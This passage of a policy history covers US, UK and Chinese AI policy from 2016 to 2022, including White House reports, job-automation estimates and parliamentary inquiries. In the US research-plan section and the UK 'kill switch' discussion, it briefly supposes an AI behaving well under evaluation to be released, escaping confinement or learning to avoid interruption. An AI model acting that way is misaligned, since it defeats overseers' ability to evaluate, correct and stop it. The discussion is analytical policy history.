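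It recommended that the new subcommittee monitor AI, report regularly to senior officials, especially on milestones, and consider reporting to the public. It also said that the government should watch progress in other countries and that industry should tell the government when milestones were likely to be reached soon. This last recommendation relied on companies' goodwill, and the committee noted that commercial laboratories still published most of their findings but that competition might make them more secretive.

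It also suggested repeating expert surveys often enough to detect changes in opinion, running prediction markets, and analysing trends in patents and publications. It cautioned that one large review had found technology forecasts more than ten years ahead were rarely better than coin flips.

The report came out a hundred days before the Obama administration ended. NITRD (2018), the federal programme that coordinates computing research, still named the subcommittee in a notice two years later, so the subcommittee continued under the next administration. It is unclear whether it ever reported on milestones. Any such reports would have gone to senior officials, who were not obliged to publish them.

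President Obama favoured watching and waiting. In an interview with the magazine Wired that autumn, which MIRI quoted, he said that general AI was still "a reasonably long way away" and that he had told his national security team to worry more about near-term threats. He saw "some prudence in thinking about benchmarks" that would show general intelligence on the horizon. He said it might come in three decades, or five, or never, and in that case "our kids, or our grandkids" would see it coming and figure it out. This approach works only if people recognise the signs early enough to complete the necessary research, which means 30 years ahead if the research takes 30 years.

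### A welcome from MIRI and an objection from Wisconsin

MIRI called the October report "very promising" and was pleased that the White House had acknowledged the debate about AI risk and recommended research on longer-term capabilities. Two years after Hawking, Russell and their colleagues had complained that the risk was neglected, a White House committee had summarised the argument for concern, reprinted a list of safety problems and cited one of MIRI's papers. MIRI's post did not dispute the claim that policy would be much the same whether or not the concerns were justified.

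Bill Hibbard, a University of Wisconsin scientist who had written a book on superintelligent machines in 2002, was much less satisfied. *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI* (Hibbard, 2016) objected to the council's remark that many people compared the promise of AI to that of mobile computing. Hibbard thought the right comparison was the first appearance of life on Earth and the evolution of the human brain. He suspected that the officials knew this and had understated AI's impact to avoid alarming the public, though he offered no evidence of their motives.

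Hibbard argued that because the mind has a physical basis, technology will inevitably produce brains as good as ours and then better ones. Natural human brains all have roughly the same intelligence, but artificial ones would vary as much as buildings and ships do. If wealth depended on intelligence, and intelligence on the size of the brain one could afford, the gap between the richest and everyone else would keep growing. Eventually, ordinary people would not understand the language the most intelligent brains used to discuss policy. The danger here is a concentration of power, which could happen even if every machine did exactly what its owner wanted.

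He did not answer the committee on timing. We can know that something is physically possible without knowing whether it will take 20 years or 200. His practical proposals were more useful. He wanted the public to have a right to know the purpose and means of all advanced AI systems, and he wanted the government to detect and analyse powerful AI around the world as it already did with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. He expected companies and armed forces to object that openness would weaken them against their competitors. Worldwide detection would be expensive, and it would make little sense if AI resembled mobile computing, so the case for this policy also depends on whether the fears are justified.

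### The research plan

The subcommittee ordered the research plan on 15 June 2016. Lynne Parker of the National Science Foundation and Jason Matheny, director of the intelligence agencies' research arm (IARPA), led the task force that wrote it. They were to concentrate on research that industry was unlikely to fund. The federal government had spent about $1.1 billion on unclassified AI research in 2015. The National Science and Technology Council set out seven strategies for such spending, in no order of importance:

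1. Invest in long-term AI research.
2. Develop ways for people and AI systems to work together.
3. Understand and address the ethical, legal and societal implications of AI.
4. Ensure that AI systems are safe and secure.
5. Build shared datasets and environments for training and testing.
6. Measure AI systems with standards and benchmarks.
7. Find out how many AI researchers the country needs.

Under the fourth strategy, the task force gave several reasons why AI systems are hard to make safe. The systems may meet conditions their designers never considered, and people may respond to them in unexpected ways. Systems that keep learning after deployment can become hard to predict. The task force also listed "goal misspecification", where the programmed goals differ from what the programmer intended because human goals are difficult to translate into computer instructions. Goal misspecification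 is the first step in the argument for AI risk, and the task force presented it as a routine engineering problem.

The task force then wrote two sentences on "long-term AI safety and value-alignment". It said that AI systems may eventually become capable of "recursive self-improvement", making substantial changes to their own software without human programmers, and it called for four kinds of research to keep such systems safe. Self-monitoring architectures would check that a system still behaved in line with its designers' original goals. Confinement strategies would keep a system from escaping while people were still evaluating it. With value learning, a system would infer what its users want, as in Bostrom's submission. Value frameworks "provably resistant to self-modification" would guarantee mathematically that a system could not remove its values by modifying itself.

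The four measures fit together reasonably well. Value learning is meant to give a system the right goals, and a resistant framework is meant to preserve them through each rewrite. Monitoring and confinement are safeguards in case either fails, but they are hard to achieve against a capable system, which might behave well under evaluation in order to be released. The task force did not discuss this problem. A footnote pointed readers to Amodei's paper and to a survey of responses to catastrophic AGI risk, so the task force clearly knew where these ideas came from.

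The plan treated long-term risk more seriously than the main report did, probably because the two documents had different purposes. The committee had to decide how much weight the risk deserved in policy, and decided it deserved little. The task force only had to list unsolved research problems, which it could do without agreement on how likely the danger was. This also limited what the list could achieve. The task force set no budget or date for any of the four problems, and its two formal recommendations were to develop a framework for carrying out the plan and to study the research workforce. On the scale of mention, assessment, commitment and action, the passage was at most a weak commitment.

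The plan also received less press than the main report, according to the Computing Research Association (CRA, 2016). The plan lasted longer as policy, though. *Trends in Responses to the RFI* (2020), by staff of NSCAI, a later federal AI commission, reports that the 2019 update kept most of the plan and added an eighth strategy, on partnerships between government and the private sector.

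## Automation and jobs in official policy, 2013–2022

In October 2016, the White House devoted about a page to superintelligence. Ten weeks later it published a report of some 45 pages on automation and jobs. Officials found job loss the easiest way to discuss AI that might transform society, because they had estimates and programs for it, and nobody had anything comparable for loss of control over AI. One estimate, that 47 percent of American jobs could be automated, came with a rough date and a ranked list of occupations. Governments also already ran training schemes and unemployment insurance.

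### How two Oxford researchers reached 47 percent

In *The Future of Employment* (2013), Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne asked which existing occupations computers could technically take over. Economists had usually assumed that computers replace routine work, which follows explicit rules. Frey and Osborne thought this assumption was out of date because machine learning did not need written rules. In 2004, for example, two economists doubted that anyone could discover the rules for a left turn against oncoming traffic, but in 2010 Google announced that it had built driverless cars.

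Frey and Osborne expected three kinds of work to stay hard for computers for another decade or two: handling irregular objects in cluttered places, creating new and valuable things, and dealing with people. They turned this expectation into an estimate in four steps.

1. **Labels.** With a group of machine-learning researchers, they picked the 70 occupations they felt surest about. They gave an occupation a 1 if computers could do all its tasks, given enough data, and a 0 if not. Cashiers got a 1 and physicians a 0.
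2. **Ratings.** From O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database of occupations, they took nine ratings that reflect the three kinds of difficult work, such as manual dexterity, originality and persuasion.
3. **Classifier.** They trained a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples how to label new ones. It combined the nine ratings into a single score f and converted the score into a probability, P = 1/(1 + e^(−f)). A score of 0 gives 50 percent, and a score of 2 gives 88 percent.
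4. **Count.** They applied the classifier to 702 occupations and called a probability above 0.7 high risk. The high-risk occupations employed 47 percent of American workers.

To test the classifier, the researchers trained it on half the labels and had it predict the other half, repeating this a hundred times. It scored almost 0.9 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This is good evidence that the researchers had labelled consistently, but not that the labels were right, since they were opinions about what machines could do. The classifier's results also contradicted some of the labels. For example, the researchers had labelled waiters as not automatable, but the classifier gave them a 0.94 probability of being automatable.

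The cut-off is also crude, because it counts either everyone in an occupation or no one. Delivery drivers, whom the researchers had labelled automatable, scored 0.69, so the 47 percent includes none of them.

Frey and Osborne made "no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated", and their figure left out wages, regulation and public resistance. It covered "some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two". Later accounts tended to leave out these cautions. The White House team wrote that a panel of experts had classified occupations, without mentioning that the experts had labelled only a tenth of them.

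### Why the OECD found 9 percent

Three researchers for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries, estimated that only 9 percent of American jobs were at risk of complete displacement. According to the Executive Office of the President's December 2016 report, *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy*, their main point was that machines take over individual tasks, while an occupation is made up of many. If a bookkeeper spends half the day entering figures and the other half reassuring clients, software that enters figures will change the job without eliminating it.

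The two approaches give very different estimates for school bus drivers. Frey and Osborne gave the occupation a probability of 0.89, which is above the cut-off, so all 505,560 jobs (the count in May 2015) are counted as at risk. The president's Council of Economic Advisers made its own estimate using the same principle as the OECD researchers. Because school bus drivers also look after the children, which a self-driving bus cannot do, it judged that 30 to 40 percent of the jobs were threatened, or roughly 152,000 to 202,000.

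The same comparison for other drivers gives a less tidy result:

| Occupation | Jobs, May 2015 | Frey and Osborne's probability | Jobs above their cut-off | Jobs threatened, by the Council's task weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School bus drivers | 505,560 | 0.89 | 505,560 | 151,670–202,220 |
| Taxi drivers and chauffeurs | 180,960 | 0.89 | 180,960 | 108,580–180,960 |
| Heavy truck drivers | 1,678,280 | 0.79 | 1,678,280 | 1,342,620–1,678,280 |
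| Delivery and light truck drivers | 826,510 | 0.69 | 0 | 165,300–495,910 |
| Transit and intercity bus drivers | 168,620 | 0.67 | 0 | 101,170–168,620 |
| Total | 3,359,930 | | 2,364,800 | about 1.9–2.7 million |

Looking at tasks lowers the count for school bus drivers and raises it for delivery van drivers, but the two methods give similar totals across all five occupations because most of these workers mainly drive. The gap between 47 and 9 percent therefore probably comes from jobs with more varied duties, such as shop assistant and secretary, which Frey and Osborne gave automation probabilities of 0.92 and 0.96.

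### Osborne and Deloitte before the Commons committee

Osborne answered the task argument in evidence to British MPs on 28 June 2016. The transcript is in the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2016), from an inquiry into robotics and AI that also covered safety. He recalled that word processors replaced the typing pools of the 1950s because they did enough of the typists' work, even though they could not make coffee or chat with colleagues. A driverless truck that cannot load bags might likewise replace a driver if it is cheap enough. If he is right, counting only the jobs that machines could do in full underestimates how many could be lost.

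Angus Knowles-Cutler, a vice chairman of the consulting firm Deloitte, which had worked with Frey and Osborne on British figures, described how his own industry had grown as work was automated. In 1985, as a graduate analyst with a hand calculator and six librarians to help him, he had spent a 12-hour day on work that a young colleague had recently done in 40 minutes. Yet he called the industry "much larger" than it was then, implying that it employed far more people. Cheaper analysis had presumably led clients to buy more of it. Neither the 47 percent nor the 9 percent estimate accounts for such growth in demand, which can determine whether automating a task eliminates jobs.

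He estimated that technology could automate about 35 percent of British jobs within 10 to 20 years. Over the previous 15 years it had destroyed about 800,000 jobs and created 3.5 million, which paid on average £10,000 a year more. But jobs paying £30,000 or less were five times as vulnerable as those paying £100,000 or more. Osborne did not think his colleague was too optimistic about the number of new jobs, but he worried about their pay, because a truck driver who lost his job might find only worse-paid service work.

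Graham Stringer, a Labour MP, asked at the session why British productivity was hardly rising if machines were replacing so much labour. Knowles-Cutler suggested that firms had little reason to install machines while labour was cheap and plentiful. This is plausible, but it makes an estimate of what is technically possible a poor guide to when it will happen. The White House team faced the same puzzle, as US productivity growth had dropped from 2.5 percent a year in the decade after 1995 to 1.0 percent in the decade after 2005.

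Some witnesses thought Britain had too few robots. Paul Mason of Innovate UK, the government's innovation agency, said that suppliers had shipped 2,400 robots to the UK in the previous year and 75,000 to China, and that British industries would suffer if they did not catch up. A government that accepted this view would want to speed up automation even while worrying about its effects on workers.

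### The White House report of December 2016

Staff from five White House offices, including Jason Furman's Council of Economic Advisers, published their report on 20 December 2016. They put the share of jobs at risk from automation over the next decade or two at 9 to 47 percent, without choosing between the two estimates. In a workforce of 138 million, the number Frey and Osborne covered, that range is 12 million to 65 million people.

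The team noted that shrinking and closing businesses already eliminated about 6 percent of American jobs every three months, while other businesses created slightly more. Even losing 47 percent of jobs evenly over 20 years would mean losing only about 0.6 percent a quarter. But a cook whose restaurant closes can look for work at another restaurant, while a truck driver replaced by a driverless truck may find that every haulage firm has switched to driverless trucks. The team conceded that much would depend on how fast and how concentrated the losses were. It cited research on workers who had lost jobs when, for instance, a plant closed. Ten or more years later, they still earned at least 10 percent less than before.

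Using Frey and Osborne's probabilities, the Council found that 83 percent of jobs paying less than $20 an hour would come under pressure from automation, compared with 31 percent of those paying $20 to $40 and 4 percent of those paying more. These figures are the share of jobs with a high probability of automation according to the title of the accompanying chart, but the median probability according to its axis label. A median of 83 percent would mean instead that about half the jobs in the band had a probability above that level. On either reading, low-paid workers were much more exposed. The OECD researchers found the same pattern by education, with 44 percent of workers who had not finished high school in highly automatable jobs, compared with 1 percent of those with a bachelor's degree.

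The team proposed three strategies:

- **Invest in AI**, for the sake of productivity, and train a larger and more diverse group of people to work on it.
- **Educate and train workers**, from early schooling to retraining in mid-career. The United States spent 0.1 percent of its output on programmes that help people into work, while other OECD countries averaged 0.6 percent.
- **Support people between jobs**, with stronger unemployment insurance, higher wages, more bargaining power, and wage insurance, which makes up part of the difference when a displaced worker has to take a lower-paid job.

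Feldman (2017) reported in the trade-press article *White House Frames AI Policy* that the team wanted to raise job-training spending sixfold, to Germany's level.

The team wrote that most of these measures would be important "regardless of AI-driven automation". The October committee had said much the same about its policies and superintelligence. The argument is more convincing for jobs, because retraining helps a worker whether they lost the old job to a robot, a foreign competitor or a recession. The right size of the programme still depends on the forecast, since preparing for 65 million people costs much more than preparing for 12 million.

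The remedies were recommendations from an administration with a month left in office. Feldman expected most of them to "fall by the wayside" under President Trump and a Republican Congress, who favoured smaller government. The White House had assessed the risk to jobs in detail but had taken no action on it.

### Machines that do nearly all the work

The White House team also considered a much larger change in a box headed "The End of Work?". Earlier machines had replaced some human skills and made others more valuable, but AI might eventually replace most of them. Income would then go to the machines' owners, and society might need "an alternative approach to resource allocation other than compensation for labor". The team called the scenario speculative and said it had included it to encourage discussion.

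It made no plan for such an economy. Its three strategies assume that there will be jobs to train people for. For large job losses, it suggested even stronger unemployment insurance and government efforts to create jobs. Feldman reported that the team also argued against a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work, although President Obama seemed open to the idea.

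A system that could do nearly all human work would come close to AGI. The team repeated the view given in October that such machines were unlikely within 20 years, and discussed only their effect on incomes. It left the question of whether people could keep control of them to a different report, although the same machines would raise both questions. Frey and Osborne, in Oxford, had connected the two subjects more closely. They thanked Nick Bostrom for his suggestions and briefly considered whole brain emulation, the copying of a human brain into a computer. They thought it would have a vast effect on employment but was unlikely to work within a decade or two.

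### The forecasts in 2026

The "decade or two" that Frey and Osborne gave in 2013 ends between 2023 and 2033. They estimated what machines could do, not what employers would do with them. Computers had taken far less than 47 percent of American jobs by 2026, but this does not refute their estimate. Total employment is a poor test because new jobs can hide the loss of old ones, as happened in Knowles-Cutler's figures for Britain. A fairer test would be whether employment has fallen more in the occupations they ranked as exposed than in those they ranked as safe.

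Parts of the ranking have aged badly. Frey and Osborne gave writers a 0.038 probability of automation and developers of software applications 0.042, against 0.90 for roofers and 0.96 for restaurant cooks. Since then, language models have learned to write prose and computer code. Frey and Osborne had thought creative work safe because nobody could state human creative values clearly enough to program them. Language models learned from examples instead, a method that, by Frey and Osborne's account, had already made it possible to automate driving without writing out all its rules.

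The White House's wage findings and some of its advice depend on the same ranking. The team expected AI to increase demand for advanced technical skills and wanted schools to prepare children for this. If programming is more exposed than roofing, some of that training will have prepared people for the wrong jobs.

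## The United Kingdom: parliamentary inquiries and new institutions, 2016–2020

In 2016, an Oxford researcher told British MPs that AI experts saw about a 10 percent chance of human-level AI in the 2020s. Five weeks later, Michael Osborne, also of Oxford, gave them evidence on jobs. The report the MPs published that October does not include the forecast. Over the next four years, a committee of the House of Lords, the unelected upper chamber of Parliament, held its own inquiry, and the government created three bodies to deal with AI. The government gave these bodies work on industrial growth and the ethical use of data, but made none of them specifically responsible for AI that might exceed human ability.

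### Why the MPs opened an inquiry

In March 2016, the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee opened the inquiry that led to its report *Robotics and artificial intelligence* (2016). The committee said it chose the subject because the government could not produce a short statement of the evidence behind its AI policy when asked. It received 67 written submissions and heard 12 witnesses. It asked about jobs and skills, economic opportunities, research funding, and social, legal and ethical issues. The last category was broad enough to include loss of control over AI, but the committee did not single that out.

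The government's evidence was thin. Officials wrote that lawyers, computer scientists, the national academies and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's data science institute, were discussing the effects of AI on the economy. They mentioned no role for the government in these discussions. When the committee asked about this, officials replied that the government did have "a role to play in managing and mitigating any risks". Geoff Mulgan, who ran the innovation charity Nesta, had already complained that it was nobody's job to work out what needed doing.

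Ministers had also promised in March 2015 to set up a leadership council for robotics, but had not done so. Rob Buckingham, an engineer who had helped write the national robotics strategy, attributed this to a change of government and "a slight change of direction".

### The "Terminator" question

Buckingham was one of four scientists and research managers on the first panel on 24 May 2016. Graham Stringer, a Labour MP, half apologised before bringing up the film "Terminator", in which a weapons system becomes self-aware and turns on people. He asked whether AI could get out of control like that and, if not, why not. Nick Jennings, until recently a government chief scientific adviser, replied that it would not trouble anyone in the room during their lifetime. Buckingham thought science fiction distracted people from jobs and growth. Philip Nelson, the chair of Research Councils UK, would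 not rule it out in the distant future, but he thought good regulation would prevent it.

Stringer's example of a self-aware, hostile machine made the danger easy to dismiss. His Labour colleague Jim Dowd had just asked the better question of how anyone could ensure that a learning system was learning what its designers intended. Stephen Muggleton, a computer scientist at Imperial College, said engineers needed a way to find exactly where such a system had failed. Jennings explained that engineers could already prove that software that does not change would do certain things and not others, if they were willing to pay for the work. Nobody knew how to do this in general for software that keeps adapting, and Nelson called this a fundamental problem.

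The panel had therefore conceded that controlling learning systems was an unsolved problem. They were reassuring about the long term mostly because they thought very capable systems were a long way off.

### A forecast, and advice on what to do about it

Owen Cotton-Barratt, a research fellow at the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's group at Oxford, spoke on the second panel before the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee. When Nicola Blackwood, the committee's Conservative chair, asked him how close general-purpose machines were, he said it was extremely hard to be confident, but that several surveys of AI experts had given similar answers. The average expert gave human-level AI an even chance of arriving by some date between 2040 and 2050, and perhaps a 10 percent chance of arriving in the 2020s. He said the experts might be too optimistic because they had chosen to work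 in the field, but that they knew the technology better than outsiders did.

A 10 percent chance over a decade, spread evenly, is about 1 percent a year. English planning rules treat land with a 1 percent annual chance of river flooding as high-risk. The comparison is imperfect, because flood estimates are based on records of past floods, while the AI figures were only opinions. Human-level AI also might not do any harm. But governments do not normally ignore a probability of this size.

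The forecast also contradicted Jennings. An MP aged 45 at the hearing would be between 69 and 79 at the date the average expert gave for even odds, so many people in the room could expect to be alive then. None of the MPs pointed this out. Blackwood repeated the 10 percent figure but put her next question to the other witness, Richard Moyes of Article 36, which campaigns on weapons. He said he had no idea about the future of general intelligence.

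When Blackwood asked what legislators should do now, Cotton-Barratt said it was too early to answer many of the long-term questions definitively, and that legislators should not try to. They should instead check that the rules they were making for current systems would still work if the systems became much more powerful, because rules are hard to change once in place. Suppose a law lets software decide on loans as long as a bank employee can review each decision. This works while the employee can follow the software's reasoning. If later software makes far more decisions, for reasons no employee understands, the required review will no longer protect anyone.

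Blackwood also asked who was working on ways to verify that a machine "has not learned to do something different" from what it was supposed to do. Cotton-Barratt answered that a few people were and there was room for many more. He agreed that for most technologies such work would be too early, since research becomes easier once there is something to examine. He thought AI was an exception because its effects could be so extreme.

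Chris Green, a Conservative MP, brought up "value alignment" between machines and human moral codes. Cotton-Barratt said researchers were still drawing up their agendas on this. He said reasonable people disagreed about whether making machines act in line with human interests would be easy or hard, but he did not think anyone should assume it would be easy. He suggested that the government support academic research on the question, or perhaps study it internally.

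These were modest requests. A minister who thought human-level AI was a century away could still have funded a few researchers and asked officials to test new rules against more capable systems.

### What the committee used

The committee published its report on 12 October 2016, the same day as the White House report on AI. Cotton-Barratt appears in it several times, but not for his forecast:

| Subject | Cotton-Barratt on 24 May | The committee in October |
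|---|---|---|
| Arrival of human-level AI | About 10 percent within the 2020s, even odds by 2040 to 2050 | No probabilities or dates, only a "continuing debate" over when and whether |
| Rules for current systems | Make them robust to much more powerful systems | Too soon for sector-wide regulation, but scrutiny should begin now |
| Alignment | May be easy or hard, and needs research in advance | Not discussed by name |
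| Transparency | Would make people happier to give very advanced systems autonomy | Would let people inspect and trust decisions, for instance in medicine |
| Health data | Large benefits, but less privacy from the same amount of data | Quoted at length |
| British research | World-leading on the effects of more general and powerful AI | World-leading on "the implications of AI" |

The committee dealt with general AI in a few sentences. It wrote that nobody had yet developed general AI, and quoted the warning by Hawking and his colleagues that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction could be "our worst mistake ever". Later it said that some of AI's more transformational effects "might still be decades away". The committee did not say whether it thought Hawking was right, so it mentioned the risk without assessing it. The White House committee had reached a conclusion that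 others could dispute.

Some of Cotton-Barratt's remarks also took on a different meaning in the committee's report. He had said that human-level AI deserved attention even if it was decades away. The committee cited this passage as evidence that witnesses wanted attention now for the legal and ethical questions raised by AI in general. Its discussion began with driverless cars and cancer prediction. He had also praised a small British research community that studied the effects of general AI on society and mostly worried about the distant future. The committee used this praise to argue that Britain was well placed to develop good governance for robotics and AI, and its formal conclusions describe the country as world-leading in considering AI's implications.

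The committee treated safety research similarly. Under verification and validation, it noted that DeepMind and Oxford researchers were working on a "kill switch", which addresses the interruptibility problem on Bostrom's list for the White House. It also cited Amodei's paper. It did not explain why a system might learn to avoid being interrupted, the step that connects this research to the argument for AI risk. Three of the MPs had visited DeepMind in June and met its co-founders Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman. The committee's note of the visit records that safety was "incredibly important" and mentions safe exploration, but not AGI.

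There are several plausible reasons for the omission. The committee's four questions were about the present and near future, and the first panel had treated the long term as a distraction. Cotton-Barratt's advice that it was too early for definitive answers may also have made it easier for the committee to leave the question out. The membership had changed too. Blackwood left the chair in July, and neither Stringer nor Dowd attended the September meeting that approved the text. But the minutes record no disagreement over the draft, so their presence might have made no difference.

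The committee discussed present-day control of weapons in more detail. Moyes wanted "meaningful human control" and explained that control weakens by degrees. A commander who picks one object to strike clearly has it, but one who sends a weapon to search a wide area for a long time, for any of a broad category of targets, cannot know where the force will fall. The government held that existing humanitarian law was sufficient and that British weapons would always be under human control. The committee reported both views and made no recommendation. Cotton-Barratt had tentatively suggested that a ban on machines deciding to take lives might be a "natural bright line", worth keeping even if crossing it had short-term benefits.

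### The proposed Commission on AI

The committee's main governance proposal was a standing Commission on Artificial Intelligence at the Alan Turing Institute. It would examine the social, ethical and legal implications of "recent and potential developments in AI", draw up principles and encourage public debate. Its members would include lawyers, philosophers, social scientists, engineers and computer scientists, as well as people from industry, charities and the public.

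The Commission would also advise the government on any regulation needed to limit AI's "progression". This was unusual language for 2016, when the White House had just reported a consensus against broad regulation of AI research. Together with the phrase "potential developments", it would have let the Commission consider AGI. However, the committee did not explain what limits it had in mind or propose a budget or legal powers.

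The idea came partly from people worried about advanced AI. The Future of Humanity Institute and three allied groups had asked for a commission like the one Mary Warnock led in the early 1980s on the ethics of in vitro fertilisation (IVF). Jennings admired the same precedent because a regulator for fertility treatment had followed it. He contrasted this with genetically modified crops, where he thought scientists had not involved the public early enough. But a commission on AGI would have had to judge a technology that did not exist, whereas Warnock examined a treatment that doctors already used, and this difference makes it harder to agree on what to regulate.

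As well as advice, the Future of Humanity Institute proposed regulatory bodies in industry and government to ensure that AI was developed safely, according to the Oxford Martin School (2016), the part of Oxford University that promoted the institute's evidence. The MPs chose the standing body and left regulation for later.

The committee was also cautious in public. Tania Mathias, the interim chair, said when introducing the report that AI had "some way to go" before it resembled the robots of Star Wars (Wired-Gov, *Government thinking on AI and robotics needs reboot*, 2016). She mainly criticised the government for having no strategy for skills or for the ethical problems AI posed.

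### The government's reply

The Turing Institute wrote to the committee within ten days and offered to take a leading role, according to the trade publication Tech Monitor. The government was slower to respond. In December an MP asked whether ministers would assess how far the White House recommendations applied to Britain. The business department replied by citing a Royal Society project on machine learning and joint work with the British Academy on data governance, the rules for how organisations collect, share and use data (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2016).

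The government formally replied to the committee on 16 January 2017, according to UK Parliament's *Robotics and artificial intelligence inquiry*. The leaders of the data governance project, Ottoline Leyser and Genevra Richardson, welcomed the reply the next day in a statement for the Royal Society (2017). They were pleased by the signal that ministers would draw on expertise to find "the best principles and the soundest regulation" for AI and machine learning. This was at most a weak commitment, with no date or responsible official, and the standing Commission never opened at the Turing Institute.

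Relying on the academies made sense for the problems ministers could already see, such as a hospital sharing patient records with a technology company. It also shifted the discussion to data governance, which determines what information a system receives and who can use the results. Data governance does much less to address the risk that a very capable system pursues the wrong objective, which could happen even if its owners had collected all its data properly.

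### The Hall–Pesenti review

The government then commissioned an independent review from Wendy Hall, a computer scientist, and Jérôme Pesenti, an AI executive, who published "Growing the Artificial Intelligence Industry in the UK" in October 2017. The Royal Society's *Response to 'Growing the Artificial Intelligence Industry in the UK'* (2017) welcomed the review as consistent with the Society's own recommendations on data, skills, support for business and research. The government's industrial strategy, published that November, made AI and data one of its "Grand Challenges".

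Unlike a commission on the ethics and limits of AI, a review on growing the industry gave ministers something they could quickly fund. In 2018 they agreed an AI Sector Deal with industry, which combined public money with contributions from companies and universities. The deal covered the review's themes of skills, research and data, and was meant to expand the industry rather than limit it.

### The Lords committee and its five principles

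The House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, chaired by the Liberal Democrat Lord Clement-Jones, was the first parliamentary committee in Britain devoted entirely to AI. Its *Collated Oral Evidence Volume* lists three witnesses as answering the first eight questions: Nick Bostrom, who wrote *Superintelligence*; Wendy Hall, who co-wrote the government's plan for the AI industry; and the Oxford computer scientist Michael Wooldridge.

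The committee published "AI in the UK: ready, willing and able?" on 16 April 2018. It concentrated on narrow AI and its nearer effects, and proposed five principles that it hoped would become the basis of a shared code:

1. Developers should build AI for the common good and the benefit of humanity.
2. AI should operate in ways that are intelligible and fair.
3. Nobody should use AI to diminish the data rights or privacy of individuals, families or communities.
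4. All citizens should have the right to an education that lets them flourish alongside AI.
5. Nobody should give AI the autonomous power to hurt, destroy or deceive human beings.

The fifth principle comes closest to advanced AI risk, and it resembles the bright line that Cotton-Barratt had suggested to MPs. It works well against a deliberate choice, such as an army's decision to let a weapon select its own targets, but it does not cover Bostrom's case, in which nobody gives the machine its destructive power. The first principle describes what an aligned system should do but not how to build one.

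Gyimah and James (2018), the ministers for science and for digital affairs, welcomed the report in their covering letter as timely and well-informed. The formal response, which followed on 28 June, was "broadly supportive", according to Wired-Gov's *Government’s response to the Lords Select Committee AI report* (2018), and the government used it to highlight the bodies it was creating. At a Lords debate that November, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Select Committee Report)* (2018), the minister acknowledged that Clement-Jones had given the government a "mixed scorecard", though Clement-Jones had also called its work a good start.

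### Three bodies without powers over companies

The new bodies had different jobs:

- **The Office for Artificial Intelligence** was a unit of civil servants shared by the business and digital departments. It coordinated AI policy and put the Sector Deal into practice.
- **The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation** advised the government on how organisations should use data and AI, and on gaps in the rules. It had its own staff and a board of outside experts.
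- **The AI Council** was a committee of people from industry, universities and public life who advised ministers. In November 2018 it had a chair, but the government had not yet set it up.

None of them could make binding rules, inspect a laboratory or force a company to disclose what it was building, though they could try to persuade ministers to legislate. The Centre came closest to the Commission the MPs had wanted, since it was meant to last and dealt with ethics. But it was part of a government department rather than an independent institute, and it focused mainly on the use of data and AI, with no explicit task of advising on limits to AI's progress.

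These remits did not exclude AGI, and an official at the Centre could have argued that the control of future systems was a gap in the rules. However, the government described the three bodies' joint purpose as meeting the Grand Challenge on AI and data and making Britain a global leader in AI. Staff judged against that purpose had little reason to spend time on a danger that might be decades away, and could have ignored it without failing in their duties. If Cotton-Barratt's survey figures had reached the Office for AI in 2018, it is not obvious which official would have been responsible for dealing with them.

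In December 2020 the Lords published "AI in the UK: No Room for Complacency", a follow-up on the progress of their earlier recommendations. In the UK Government's *Government Response to the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2021), ministers took the title's warning seriously, noted that the AI Council's new Roadmap echoed it, and understood the Lords to be asking them to "double down on ambitions". Experts had given human-level AI a 10 percent chance of arriving in the decade that had just begun. The National AI Strategy and a separate Lords inquiry into extreme risks, both in 2021, addressed the longer-term dangers instead.

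## China: from the 2017 development plan to binding algorithm rules, 2017–2022

By March 2022, China's internet regulator could fine a company for failing to register its algorithms, while none of Britain's new AI bodies could give a company an order. The Chinese regulator's main aim was to control what people saw online, and its rules did not cover AI that might exceed human ability. Research institutes and a committee of the science ministry wrote about more advanced AI, but no court or regulator enforced what they wrote.

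### The State Council's plan of July 2017

More than 280 million people in China watched AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol live. *The Chinese approach to artificial intelligence* (Roberts, Cowls and colleagues, 2020) reports that two government insiders called the match a "Sputnik moment" for Chinese AI. Earlier official plans had treated AI as one useful technology among many. On 20 July 2017 the State Council, roughly the equivalent of a cabinet, published a strategy for AI alone, the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. DigiChina, a project that translates Chinese technology policy, provides the English text in *Full Translation* (2017).

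The council set targets for three dates:

| By | Core AI industry | Related industries | Position in the world | Rules and safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Over 150 billion yuan | Over 1 trillion yuan | Level with the leading countries | First ethical norms, policies and regulations in some areas |
| 2025 | Over 400 billion yuan | Over 5 trillion yuan | Ahead in some technologies and applications | First AI laws, and the ability to assess and control AI security |
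| 2030 | Over 1 trillion yuan | Over 10 trillion yuan | The main centre of AI innovation | Fuller laws, ethical norms and policies |

The last target for the core industry was worth about $147 billion at the exchange rate Roberts and colleagues used. To meet all three targets, the core industry would have to grow by about 22 percent a year from 2020 to 2025 and 20 percent a year after that.

The council admitted that China lagged behind developed countries in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips, and had far too few top researchers. It saw AI as a way to raise productivity, care for an ageing population and strengthen the armed forces. It also expected AI to help the state maintain social stability by detecting changes in public mood early enough for the state to respond.

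### What the council wrote about safety

The council wanted AI to be "safe, reliable, and controllable". Sheehan (2023), in *China’s AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, points out that the Chinese word *anquan* can mean either safety or security. The phrase could therefore apply equally to preventing robots from injuring workers and to protecting networks from hackers.

One part of the plan described a system for supervising and evaluating AI. Officials would study how AI affected national security and set up an early-warning mechanism. Evaluators would assess AI products for complexity, risk, uncertainty and interpretability (how well people can understand why a system does what it does). They would use standard test methods and a shared test platform, and could certify products as secure. Regulators would hold designers accountable and supervise how others used the finished product.

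This is more detailed than anything the British government had proposed by then, and much of it would be useful for controlling a very capable system. But the council was concerned with other dangers, and told officials to concentrate on employment in the near term and social ethics in the long term.

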